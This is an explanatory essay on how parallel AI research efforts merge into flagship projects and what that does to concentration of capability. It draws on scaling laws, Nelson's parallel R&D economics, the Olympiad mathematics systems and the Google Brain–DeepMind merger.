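# How parallel AI research efforts merge into single flagship projects, and what this does to the concentration of capability

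## Why separate research lines merge, and when keeping them apart pays

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) tends to start in several places at once, with different teams trying different techniques and different companies paying for them. Some of these lines later merge when researchers settle on the same technique, a company puts two laboratories under one head, or one company buys another. The result is often a flagship model, the one general model to which a developer gives most of its people and computing power.

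Such mergers affect the concentration of capability, meaning how far a few organisations hold the strongest AI systems or the means to build them. These are mostly frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability. Merging can make a system stronger because scattered people and machines now work on one project. It can also leave fewer independent attempts at a hard problem, and fewer people in a position to notice when the main attempt goes wrong. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what merges.

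### Methods, teams and owners

In convergence of methods, research lines that began with different techniques come to use the same combined technique, without any laboratories having to merge. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presents a training recipe called ScaleRL, built almost entirely from parts that other groups had published. The French company Mistral had already used its method for keeping processors busy, and a loss function and a fix for rounding errors came from the Chinese company MiniMax. The team then removed one part at a time and retrained, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The full recipe did slightly better than the versions with a part removed, mostly in efficiency rather than in the final score.

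Research teams can share an owner and still work separately. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, but for nine years DeepMind worked separately from Google Brain, Google's own AI research group. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher as separate entries among the large models of the day. Both models used the same basic network design, so the teams' methods had converged well before the teams merged.

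In 2023 Google, which already owned both teams, merged them under one leadership, as its senior scientist Jeff Dean had urged in a memo. This is an example of consolidation, in which separate teams, budgets or companies come under one leadership and one plan.

These forms of merging affect concentration differently. Published methods can spread capability, since anyone with enough processors can use them. A change of owner doesn't reduce the number of research lines until somebody decides to cut one. Putting teams under a single plan is most likely to remove lines, and a company can usually do this with its own teams without anyone else's permission.

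### Language models, training compute and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Almost all large models use the transformer, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017. Text contains arithmetic, program code, law and gossip, so a model that predicts it well acquires many skills at once. One general model can therefore take over work from specialised systems, such as those that prove theorems.

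Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the correction afterwards takes about twice as many operations. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. A developer can typically afford only one run of the largest size, so two teams in one company that each want such a run compete for the same processors.

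Reinforcement learning follows this first stage, called pre-training. The model tries answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute on it as on pre-training for its R1-Zero model, but OpenAI's use then rose more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of strategies a model uses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 answers per question before and after such training and found that the average number of distinct solution strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained models often did better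 than the originals on a single attempt but worse over 1,024 attempts, though on a puzzle that one original model almost never solved, training improved both results.

### What pooling buys

The usual argument for pooling is that a bigger training run makes a better model. How much better? Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final loss with the formula

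L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss above E is called the reducible loss because more compute can remove it.

Now take a developer with a fixed budget C. It can train a large model on little text or a small model on much text, so long as 6ND = C. Put D = C/(6N) into the formula, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. The best split satisfies

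αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so the two penalties always stand in the same ratio and shrink together. Solving for the two quantities gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Put either one back into its penalty term and the same power of compute comes out:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the fitted values the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15.

Suppose two developers with equal compute budgets pool their compute to train one model instead of training one each. The shared model's reducible loss is 2^(−0.15), or 0.90, times what each would have had alone, a reduction of about 10 percent. Pooling five equal budgets reduces it by about 22 percent. The changes look even smaller in absolute terms. At Gopher's compute budget, the formula puts the best total loss near 1.93, of which 0.24 is reducible. Pooling two such budgets lowers the total to 1.91, and pooling five lowers it to 1.88. Halving the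 reducible loss would take about ninety equal budgets.

These figures show that the returns from pooling diminish quickly. Pooling may still be worthwhile, because small differences in loss can matter a lot for what a model can do, but anyone who wants to justify a merger by compute alone should say which ability they expect to gain from the last few hundredths of reduction in loss.

### What has changed since 2022

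The 2022 formula describes pre-training on fresh text, and later work has corrected both its numbers and the range of cases it covers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a published plot and found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed values less accurate. Their own fit gives α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which raises the compute exponent to 0.178. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on another body of web text and got 0.353 for both α and β, which gives a compute exponent of 0.176. With these values, pooling two budgets cuts the reducible loss by about 12 percent and pooling five cuts it by about 25 percent, so the estimated benefit of pooling barely changes. The main recommendation from 2022, to increase model size and training text in proportion,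 also still holds.

Dividing a compute budget better between parameters and training text can reduce a model's loss as much as pooling several budgets. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Under the original Chinchilla scaling formula, its reducible loss is about 19 percent lower than Gopher's, the same reduction as from pooling four budgets. With the formula's corrected values, the reduction is 14 percent, still more than pooling two budgets would give.

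Forecasting what a hundredfold national project would achieve is much less reliable than estimating the effect of pooling two or five budgets, because it requires extrapolating much further. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. The curves that differed most at 300 times the largest run gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap between small runs and large targets grew.

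Many developers also now train a small model on far more text than the 2022 rule advises, because a small model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Text is running short, too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of pre-training compute at fourfold a year and the growth of web text at 3 percent. Two companies that pool their processors do not get twice the text, because both were already training mostly on the same web text.

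The next experiment by Kim and colleagues complicates the simple argument for pooling. They held the training text at 200 million tokens and compared a single model, made larger and larger, with an ensemble, in which several models of 300 million parameters train separately and then average their predictions. An ensemble of three reached a lower loss than the best they extrapolated for a single model of any size. They then trained one small model to copy an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain. The models were tiny, and the separate runs differed only in random starting values and the order of the data, much less than the work of separate laboratories would differ. Still, in this experiment, keeping the runs apart and merging them afterwards produced a better single model.

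Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. Khatri and colleagues found that success rates rise in an S-shape towards a ceiling as compute increases. A run that has used compute C has achieved a share 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b) of the possible gain, where C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain and b is the steepness. With b = 2, about what they measured for ScaleRL, doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share from 50 to 80 percent. The next doubling adds 14 points and the one after that adds 4. For a fixed model and fixed training data, changing the recipe can raise the ceiling, but adding processors cannot. In one test, MiniMax's rounding fix raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that did best with little compute also fell behind with more, so a developer that commits to one research line early may choose the wrong one.

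### Nelson's argument for parallel research

A pooled effort follows a single plan, which may be a bad one. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, based the classic case for parallel work on that risk. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he asked how many competing projects the Air Force should start when nobody can tell in advance which is best. The best-known version of his argument is in a 1961 paper.

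*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes Nelson's 1961 example of developing a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs a further $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which can still reach service but needs $100 million and 50 months. The buyer builds one or more prototypes and then develops the best. Scherer adds the option, which Nelson left out, of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one.

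| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

In Nelson's example, building two prototypes in parallel is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of having a good design from 0.40 to 0.64, which saves an average of $12 million in later development. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three in parallel is best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". Scherer weakened this case somewhat by adding that a patient buyer does better trying designs one at a time, especially if the buyer can learn from failures. The case for parallel work is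 stronger when time is short or the prize is large.

Suppose, leaving prices aside, that two approaches each have a 0.3 chance of success, independent of each other. Both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.51. Merging them into one approach with both budgets is worthwhile only if the extra money raises that approach's chance of success from 0.3 to more than 0.51, an increase of over 70 percent. With five approaches, the merged effort has to beat 0.83. The pooling calculations give no reason to think such increases are easy, but they measure loss rather than the chance of success. A slightly lower loss may make no difference to one problem but be enough to solve another that was just out of reach.

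When research efforts merge under one owner, that owner can still pursue several methods. According to Scherer, US authorities in 1942 backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge, one of the two favourites in December 1941, proved too difficult to develop, and the authorities cancelled its plant within a year. If they had backed only the centrifuge, they would have had no other method under way.

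If two companies run one approach each, society has a 0.51 chance of getting a success, but each company's own chance is only 0.3. Scherer points out that when society gains more from an invention than the inventor can collect, the socially best number of parallel paths is higher than the most profitable number, though a race to be first may narrow the gap. Closing a research line can therefore be the right financial decision for a company even when society would benefit from keeping it open.

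Research lines need not stay separate forever. Nelson thought parallel projects most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) describes pursuing two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. In AI, small experiments cost far less than flagship runs, which suggests pursuing many lines early and merging them before the flagship run, though it is hard to know when the choice is clear.

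### Correlated approaches and complements

The figure of 0.51 is correct only if the two approaches fail independently. Let ρ be the correlation between their successes. Then the chance that both succeed is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, and the chance that at least one does is 0.51 − 0.21ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a merged project needs only about a 0.41 chance of success to match two separate ones. At ρ = 1, it needs only 0.30, because the two approaches always succeed or fail together and dropping one doesn't lower the chance of success.

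Separate ownership does not guarantee a low ρ. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and MT-NLG, all listed by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, came from different developers, but each was trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. The prevailing advice, from OpenAI researchers in 2020, was to spend extra compute mainly on a bigger model. If the Chinchilla result is right, all four developers made the same mistake. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argue more generally that when a problem is on the public agenda, many of the strategies for attacking it are public too, so rivals choose from the same list. Measures of market concentration, which count firms and their shares, do not capture this overlap. But consolidation can increase the overlap because, as Scherer notes, a single organisation that runs several trials may favour the same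 broad approach in all of them.

The discussion so far concerns substitutes, where either approach would be enough, but some research lines are complements, which work only together. Suppose a system needs both a better model and a better way of checking the model's answers, and two teams each have a 0.3 chance of producing one of them. If the teams never exchange results, the chance of a working system is zero. If they combine their work and their chances are independent, it is 0.09, so almost any merger that brings the halves together is a gain. Correlation between the teams' successes, which hurts with substitutes, helps here, raising the chance to about 0.2 at ρ = 0.5.

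It is often hard to tell whether parts are complements. The ScaleRL experiments suggest testing this by removing one part. If the result collapses, the part was a complement. In ScaleRL it mostly did not. The rounding fix, which had mattered a great deal in the older recipe, still helped the larger of two models but made little difference to the smaller one once the other parts were in place, so the parts were to some extent substitutes. ScaleRL also shows that complements can be combined without merging teams or owners, provided that their developers publish them. The argument for a full merger is strongest when two parts depend on each other and the companies that hold them keep them secret.

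### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to the move from specialised to general systems in Olympiad mathematics, the reorganisations at Google, OpenAI and Meta, the deals around SpaceX and xAI, and proposals for a government-backed project. Did methods, teams, owners or some mixture of these merge? Who decided, and could anyone else have refused? What did the participants gain, and did the gain come from pooling compute or from combining complements that had been separate?

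An assessment of a merger should examine the losses with equal care. It should establish what the developer dropped, and whether that work was a near copy of the main line or an independent bet. It should also record who left, because a researcher can continue a line of work elsewhere, which may undo part of the merger. Finally, it should note whether outsiders could see the methods, the model's parameters or the test results afterwards, or only a product.

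## Olympiad mathematics, from specialised systems to general language models

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school students six problems a year, each worth seven points. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two specialised systems. A year later it reached gold with a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, and OpenAI reported the same score for its own general model. This is probably the clearest case of AI methods converging. A way of learning first proved in game-playing programs was later used in language models, and the specialised systems and general models were tested on the same contest.

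### How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program checks every step of a proof. Lean users build proofs from tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a loop with three parts. A language model with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, tries these suggestions and concentrates on the promising branches. Lean runs each tactic and rejects the invalid ones. Each tactic reduces the reward by one point, so training favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the part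 with the longest proof counts towards the reward, which encourages the system to divide a problem evenly.

People have written few problems in Lean, so the team had to make its own. A specially trained version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Bad translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or refute them. AlphaProof trained on the statements for about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI chip), learning from each proof or disproof that Lean confirmed. The specialised system therefore already depended on a general model for its training problems.

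AlphaProof keeps learning during the test when it faces the hardest problems. It generates many variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and trains on those until it can prove the original. On past IMO problems outside geometry, Hubert and colleagues measured a success rate of 33.2 percent with two TPU-minutes of search per problem, 43.7 percent with 12 TPU-hours, and 58.3 percent with 500 TPU-days of extra training. Reaching the highest rate took 360,000 times as much compute as reaching the lowest. Even then, the system solved only about a fifth of the combinatorics problems, compared with nearly three quarters of those in algebra and number theory.

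Lean's library didn't cover Olympiad geometry well, so AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problems. Its symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies fixed rules of deduction until no new fact appears. Many geometry problems can't be solved this way without an auxiliary construction, such as a point that isn't in the original diagram. A Gemini-based language model proposes one, and the engine runs again. Several searches with different settings run in parallel and share the facts they prove through a database. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. The engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42, slightly above their estimate of 40.9 for an average gold medallist.

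### Silver in 2024

Neither system could read the problems as written, so experts translated them into formal language by hand. Four of the problems also required finding an answer before there was anything to prove. For those, the team used the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model to generate hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

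Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers awarded the combined system 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. The system depended on human translators and took far more time than the two sessions of four and a half hours that students get.

That summer Google was also testing a Gemini system that reasoned in ordinary language and didn't need problems translated into a formal language. Google DeepMind said the system had shown "great promise" on the 2024 problems but gave no score. Thang Luong led both this project and AlphaGeometry 2, and at least three other researchers contributed to both. Google was in effect doing what Nelson recommended for fighter aircraft, funding rival approaches while it was still unclear which would work best.

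Some results suggested that the specialised parts might become unnecessary. Chervonyi and colleagues found that models trained in ordinary language proposed constructions about as well as models trained in a special geometry code, and that a language model could write whole proofs without the engine. But models trained in different ways had learned slightly different skills, and the combined search solved more problems when it used all of them. Kim and colleagues similarly found in their ensemble experiments that separately trained models did better together than one model alone.

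### Gold in 2025, and who checked it

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model pursues several lines of reasoning at once, solved five of the six official IMO problems within the students' time limit. Both the problems and its proofs were in ordinary language. IMO coordinators graded the work at 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI had announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model two days earlier, but outside the official grading. Three former IMO medallists recruited by OpenAI marked each proof separately and then agreed on the score. OpenAI published the proofs, but grading by markers the company chose is weaker evidence than grading by the contest's coordinators.

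General language models improved abruptly. Chervonyi and colleagues reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model had solved none of the 50 geometry problems. Five months later, both companies' new models solved that year's geometry problem and four others. Publicly available models were still well behind. When the MathArena project at ETH Zurich tested them on the 2025 problems, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the bronze threshold of 19.

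In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview from February 2026, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called the winning model "roughly the production model with a little bit more inference budget", meaning more computing time per answer. Google's 2025 announcement described more preparation than that. The company had given this version extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints on how to approach the IMO. So some of the specialised work had moved into the training of the general model.

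Proofs are harder to check outside the contest. In the interview, Dean listed open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős among the problems that models were tackling in ordinary language. An open problem has no official solution or marking scheme, so a claimed proof counts for little until specialists have read it or someone has formalised it in Lean.

### The recipe that joined the two lines

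AlphaProof proposes proof steps, has a program check them and learns from those that pass. Reasoning models learn in much the same way, but work in ordinary text. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a simple program checks them by comparing the final answer with a known one or, for computer code, by running tests. Training then favours the solutions that did better than average.

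DeepSeek turned "better than average" into a formula. If the model writes G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G, the training signal for solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution therefore gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Good training problems are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time. The formula also removes the need for a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going, which AlphaZero and AlphaProof both use.

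DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, published in January 2025, showed how much a general model can improve at mathematics through rewards alone. DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3-Base no worked solutions to imitate and rewarded it only for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. It tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and therefore easy to check. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent (77.9 percent in the version that *Nature* published that September). Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts gave 86.7 percent. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it began to go back and correct itself. For the released R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of written examples at the start and further rounds of training, mostly to make the output readable and useful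 beyond mathematics. It reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME.

The general language models did without the tree search. DeepSeek had tried one in the style of AlphaZero and given up, because a text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves and the team couldn't train a good enough estimate of which were promising, though it did not conclude that search can never work. A reasoning model instead tries an approach, detects that it fails and starts again, all within one long piece of text.

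The shift to general language models also lost Lean's checking of every step. An AIME checker checks only the final number, so training can reward a right answer that rests on a bad argument. Hubert and colleagues make this point in defence of formal proof, and it matters at the IMO, where contestants earn their marks for the argument. In the interview, Dean described one way to address this, which is to have another model, or the same model with different instructions, judge the work. Such a judge may share the errors of the model it grades.

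### Discovered separately, or passed around?

OpenAI had shown o1 in September 2024. It said accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, and it reported 74 percent on the same AIME with a single attempt per problem. It kept the training method and the model's raw reasoning secret. R1 appeared four months later, and within days the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, which scored 77.5 percent. Moonshot had also left out the tree search, the learned estimate of progress and any reward for individual steps.

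R1 and k1.5 were separate efforts, since neither company could have copied the other's training run in a few days. But both came after o1, when OpenAI had already told every competitor that the approach worked at scale. Finding that out is often the most expensive part of research, and a laboratory that already knows an approach works can stop funding the alternatives.

Most of the techniques had also been published. Researchers had been training language models on their own correct solutions since at least 2022, and DeepSeek published its reward formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, which is good evidence that it was already working in this direction. Researchers also carry ideas between projects, most clearly inside Google, where the same people worked on the symbolic geometry system and the natural-language one. Links between companies are looser. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot,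 co-wrote a well-known 2019 paper on language models with Quoc Le of Google, who later worked on AlphaGeometry 2. This shows a shared background in the field rather than a leak of o1's method.

Model outputs are the most disputed channel. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, the model scored 47.0 percent on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model to imitate R1's solutions, it scored 72.6 percent. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek learning from its models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers later denied doing so deliberately, but accepted that web pages in their base model's training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody could have copied o1's raw reasoning directly, because OpenAI hid it.

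On balance, the recipe seems to have come from parallel work that drew on shared public materials and was sped up by OpenAI's demonstration. The three companies had separate owners and budgets, but their bets were strongly correlated. Counting them as three independent attempts at machine reasoning would have overstated how many different ideas were being tested.

### Dean's claim and its exceptions

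Dean concluded from the Olympiad that general models "will win out over specialized ones in most cases", as he told the Latent Space interviewers. He compared the change to the years from 2013 to 2016, when developers trained separate models to recognise street signs and speech. He also said he had never seen why AI should need a separate symbolic machine, since people manipulate symbols without having one in their heads. The analogy is suggestive but not strong evidence, because people who need certainty use paper, calculators and proof checkers. Dean also has an institutional stake, since he had urged Google to merge its laboratories. He recalls in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that he did so because separate efforts were fragmenting the company's compute.

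He gave exceptions in the same conversation. Google won't train Gemini on all the robotics data it could, because the general model needs a balanced mix of data. He said anyone who wants a really good robotics model should start from Gemini and train it further on robotics data, though this might make it worse at translation. Hospitals and other organisations hold health records that Google can't use, and a model trained on those with the owner's help might beat a general model trained on public data. He also liked the idea of modular models, in which a base model calls on a health or robotics module when needed.

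In each of these exceptions, the specialised model or module still starts from a general model or works alongside one, so a health-care company would depend on whichever developer supplies the general model. One of the interviewers also pointed out that the general model keeps improving while the specialist collects extra data. Dean's answer was mostly about private data. General developers' lack of access to that data is a reason for health-care models to stay separate, even if general models are better learners.

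### The lines that stayed separate

Formal provers persisted after 2025. The Chinese company ByteDance built Seed-Prover, which proved five of the six 2025 IMO problems in formal language, one of them after the deadline. The American start-up Harmonic reported gold-level results on the same problems for Aristotle, with proofs that Lean had checked. Both systems are hybrids. Seed-Prover is a language model trained by reinforcement learning that revises its proofs using Lean's error messages, while Aristotle plans lemmas informally and then proves them formally. Both also have a dedicated geometry engine. They are separate products, but their methods have become much more like those of the flagship models.

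Specialised systems still offer certainty about each step. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together settled Erdős problem 728, with the general model supplying an argument and Aristotle turning it into a Lean proof. This looks more like a division of labour than a victory for either kind of system. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the question Erdős asked, because Lean confirms only that the proof fits that statement.

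*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, which uses heuristics instead of a neural network to pick its extra points. It solved 28 of 30 past IMO problems, and it solved the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems within 20 seconds each. Even adding points at random solved 25 of the 30, as many as the first AlphaGeometry, so a good deal of the credit for AlphaGeometry's success belongs to the deduction engine rather than the language model. A former IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand, because the team suspected that bugs in AlphaGeometry's code could let false proofs through. Software of this kind needs little computing power, so a small group can own and inspect it, which isn't true of a flagship model or of AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues themselves say that AlphaProof's training is probably beyond most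 academic groups.

The other specialised systems that have survived work mainly with data other than text. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on known protein structures and related sequences. It trained its weather model, GraphCast, on about four decades of reconstructed weather records, and reported in 2023 that GraphCast beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU. A language model can be used to request or explain such a forecast, but it has no obvious advantage in computing one, and a small dedicated network needs far less computing power to run.

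Dean's claim therefore holds up well for problems that people can state in words and whose answers they can check. It is weaker where the data come from instruments or belong to somebody else, or where the user needs proof rather than a probably correct answer. In some of those cases, people may still use the general model to reach the specialised system. Google would then deal directly with the user even if somebody else owned the best protein or weather model.

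### Has AI research as a whole narrowed?

One contest can't show whether the whole field is converging. To study that question, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, started with the 1.84 million papers posted on the arXiv preprint server by August 2020 and picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. They then used an algorithm to group words that tend to occur together into topics, and kept more than 550 after discarding the vague ones.

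They measured diversity in three ways. Balance asks how evenly papers spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each has, so a field can score well on it while nearly everyone works on the same thing. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two considerations:

Σ p_i p_j d_ij

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of two topics, and d_ij is the distance between them, which is large when papers seldom combine the two. The sum runs over all pairs of topics. It falls when work concentrates on one topic or moves from distant topics to closely related ones.

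The balance and Rao–Stirling measures of diversity both rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread into new uses, then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure levelled off earlier. The result held with a different way of selecting papers, a different topic algorithm and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year. "Narrowing" is a strong word for this, and the title rightly poses it as a question, because the evidence shows that diversity stopped growing, with hints of a decline.

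The results on companies bear more directly on concentration. Klinger and colleagues found that research involving companies was less diverse on all three measures, with more work on language, vision and computing hardware and less on health and the social effects of AI. These papers also received about twice as many citations, even after adjusting for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. Some of the most prestigious American universities, which collaborate a lot with companies, also had narrow research profiles. The study is descriptive, so it doesn't establish whether companies pulled the field towards deep learning or moved there because it was producing results. It also leaves out research that companies didn't publish.

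Newer work suggests that computer science research has continued to converge. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. The average distance between papers barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost linearly, and slightly more slowly after 2021, so the trend began well before ChatGPT. They attribute it to the field gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

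This is compatible with the rise in diversity that Klinger and colleagues found up to 2017, because the two studies measure different things. As AI spreads through computer science, AI research can become more varied while computer science as a whole becomes more uniform. Changes in format may also explain some of the fall. Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of an apparent decline in biomedical diversity came from standard notices that journals had added to papers, and in their own data, computer science papers also adopted a common layout over the same period.

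The leading conferences have changed faster than the rest of the field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared papers up to 2022 and found that NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, had moved towards the topics of ICLR, which was founded for deep learning, while other machine-learning papers drifted away from them. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that by 2024 papers on language models made up over 60 percent of papers at language-processing conferences and around 20 percent at machine-learning conferences.

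Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Papers with a language-model keyword numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022 but reached 3,720 in 2025. Machine translation, once a central subject at the language conference ACL, has been flat since 2022. Over the same period, the total number of papers at the five conferences rose from 8,733 to 19,800. Even without the language-model papers, the total nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Many of those other papers are probably on diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators, which surged at the same time. Even so, the older research areas' share of papers has fallen much faster than their number of researchers.

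## Google Brain, DeepMind and Gemini

Gemini, the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, grew out of Google Brain and DeepMind, which Google merged in stages between 2023 and 2026. Over the same period, Google's models rose from behind OpenAI's to first place in independent rankings, fell to about eighth and climbed back to third. The case is unusually well documented, but these swings make it hard to tell what effect the merger had.

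### Two laboratories with overlapping models

Google Brain was part of Google Research in California. Under Jeff Dean it pursued Pathways, a plan for one very large model that would handle many tasks and kinds of data while using only part of its network for each task. It also trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. DeepMind, in London, was famous for AlphaFold and for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside Google thought DeepMind's ideas might have no direct use in products. But DeepMind also built its own language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and a model called Flamingo that answered questions about images.

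The Chinchilla scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how much Google lost by keeping the two labs separate. In spring 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla about a week before Google Brain published PaLM. Brain had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, whereas DeepMind had used 20 per parameter. Dividing PaLM's compute optimally between model size and training data would have cut its reducible loss by about 18 percent under the original formula, or about 9 percent with the corrected values. Pooling two equal compute budgets cuts reducible loss by 10 to 12 percent, so DeepMind's finding was worth roughly as much to Brain as a second lab's processors. But Brain could apply the finding from the published paper alone. In May 2023, Google released PaLM 2, a smaller model trained on more text.

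Dean told the Latent Space interviewers that he had written a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Google Research had separate efforts on language models and on models for images and text, and DeepMind had Chinchilla and Flamingo. Each effort used some of the company's compute and best people. Dean proposed a single project to train one model that would handle several kinds of data from the start. He also chose the name Gemini, Latin for twins, because of the two laboratories.

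In a May 2026 conversation, which The Transcript Desk published in edited form, Dean remembered the memo as half a page long and suggested that Google release it. Google hadn't done so by then, so the evidence for the memo's contents is Dean's recollection after the project had succeeded. The edited transcript credits one joke to two speakers, so its wording is less reliable than its substance.

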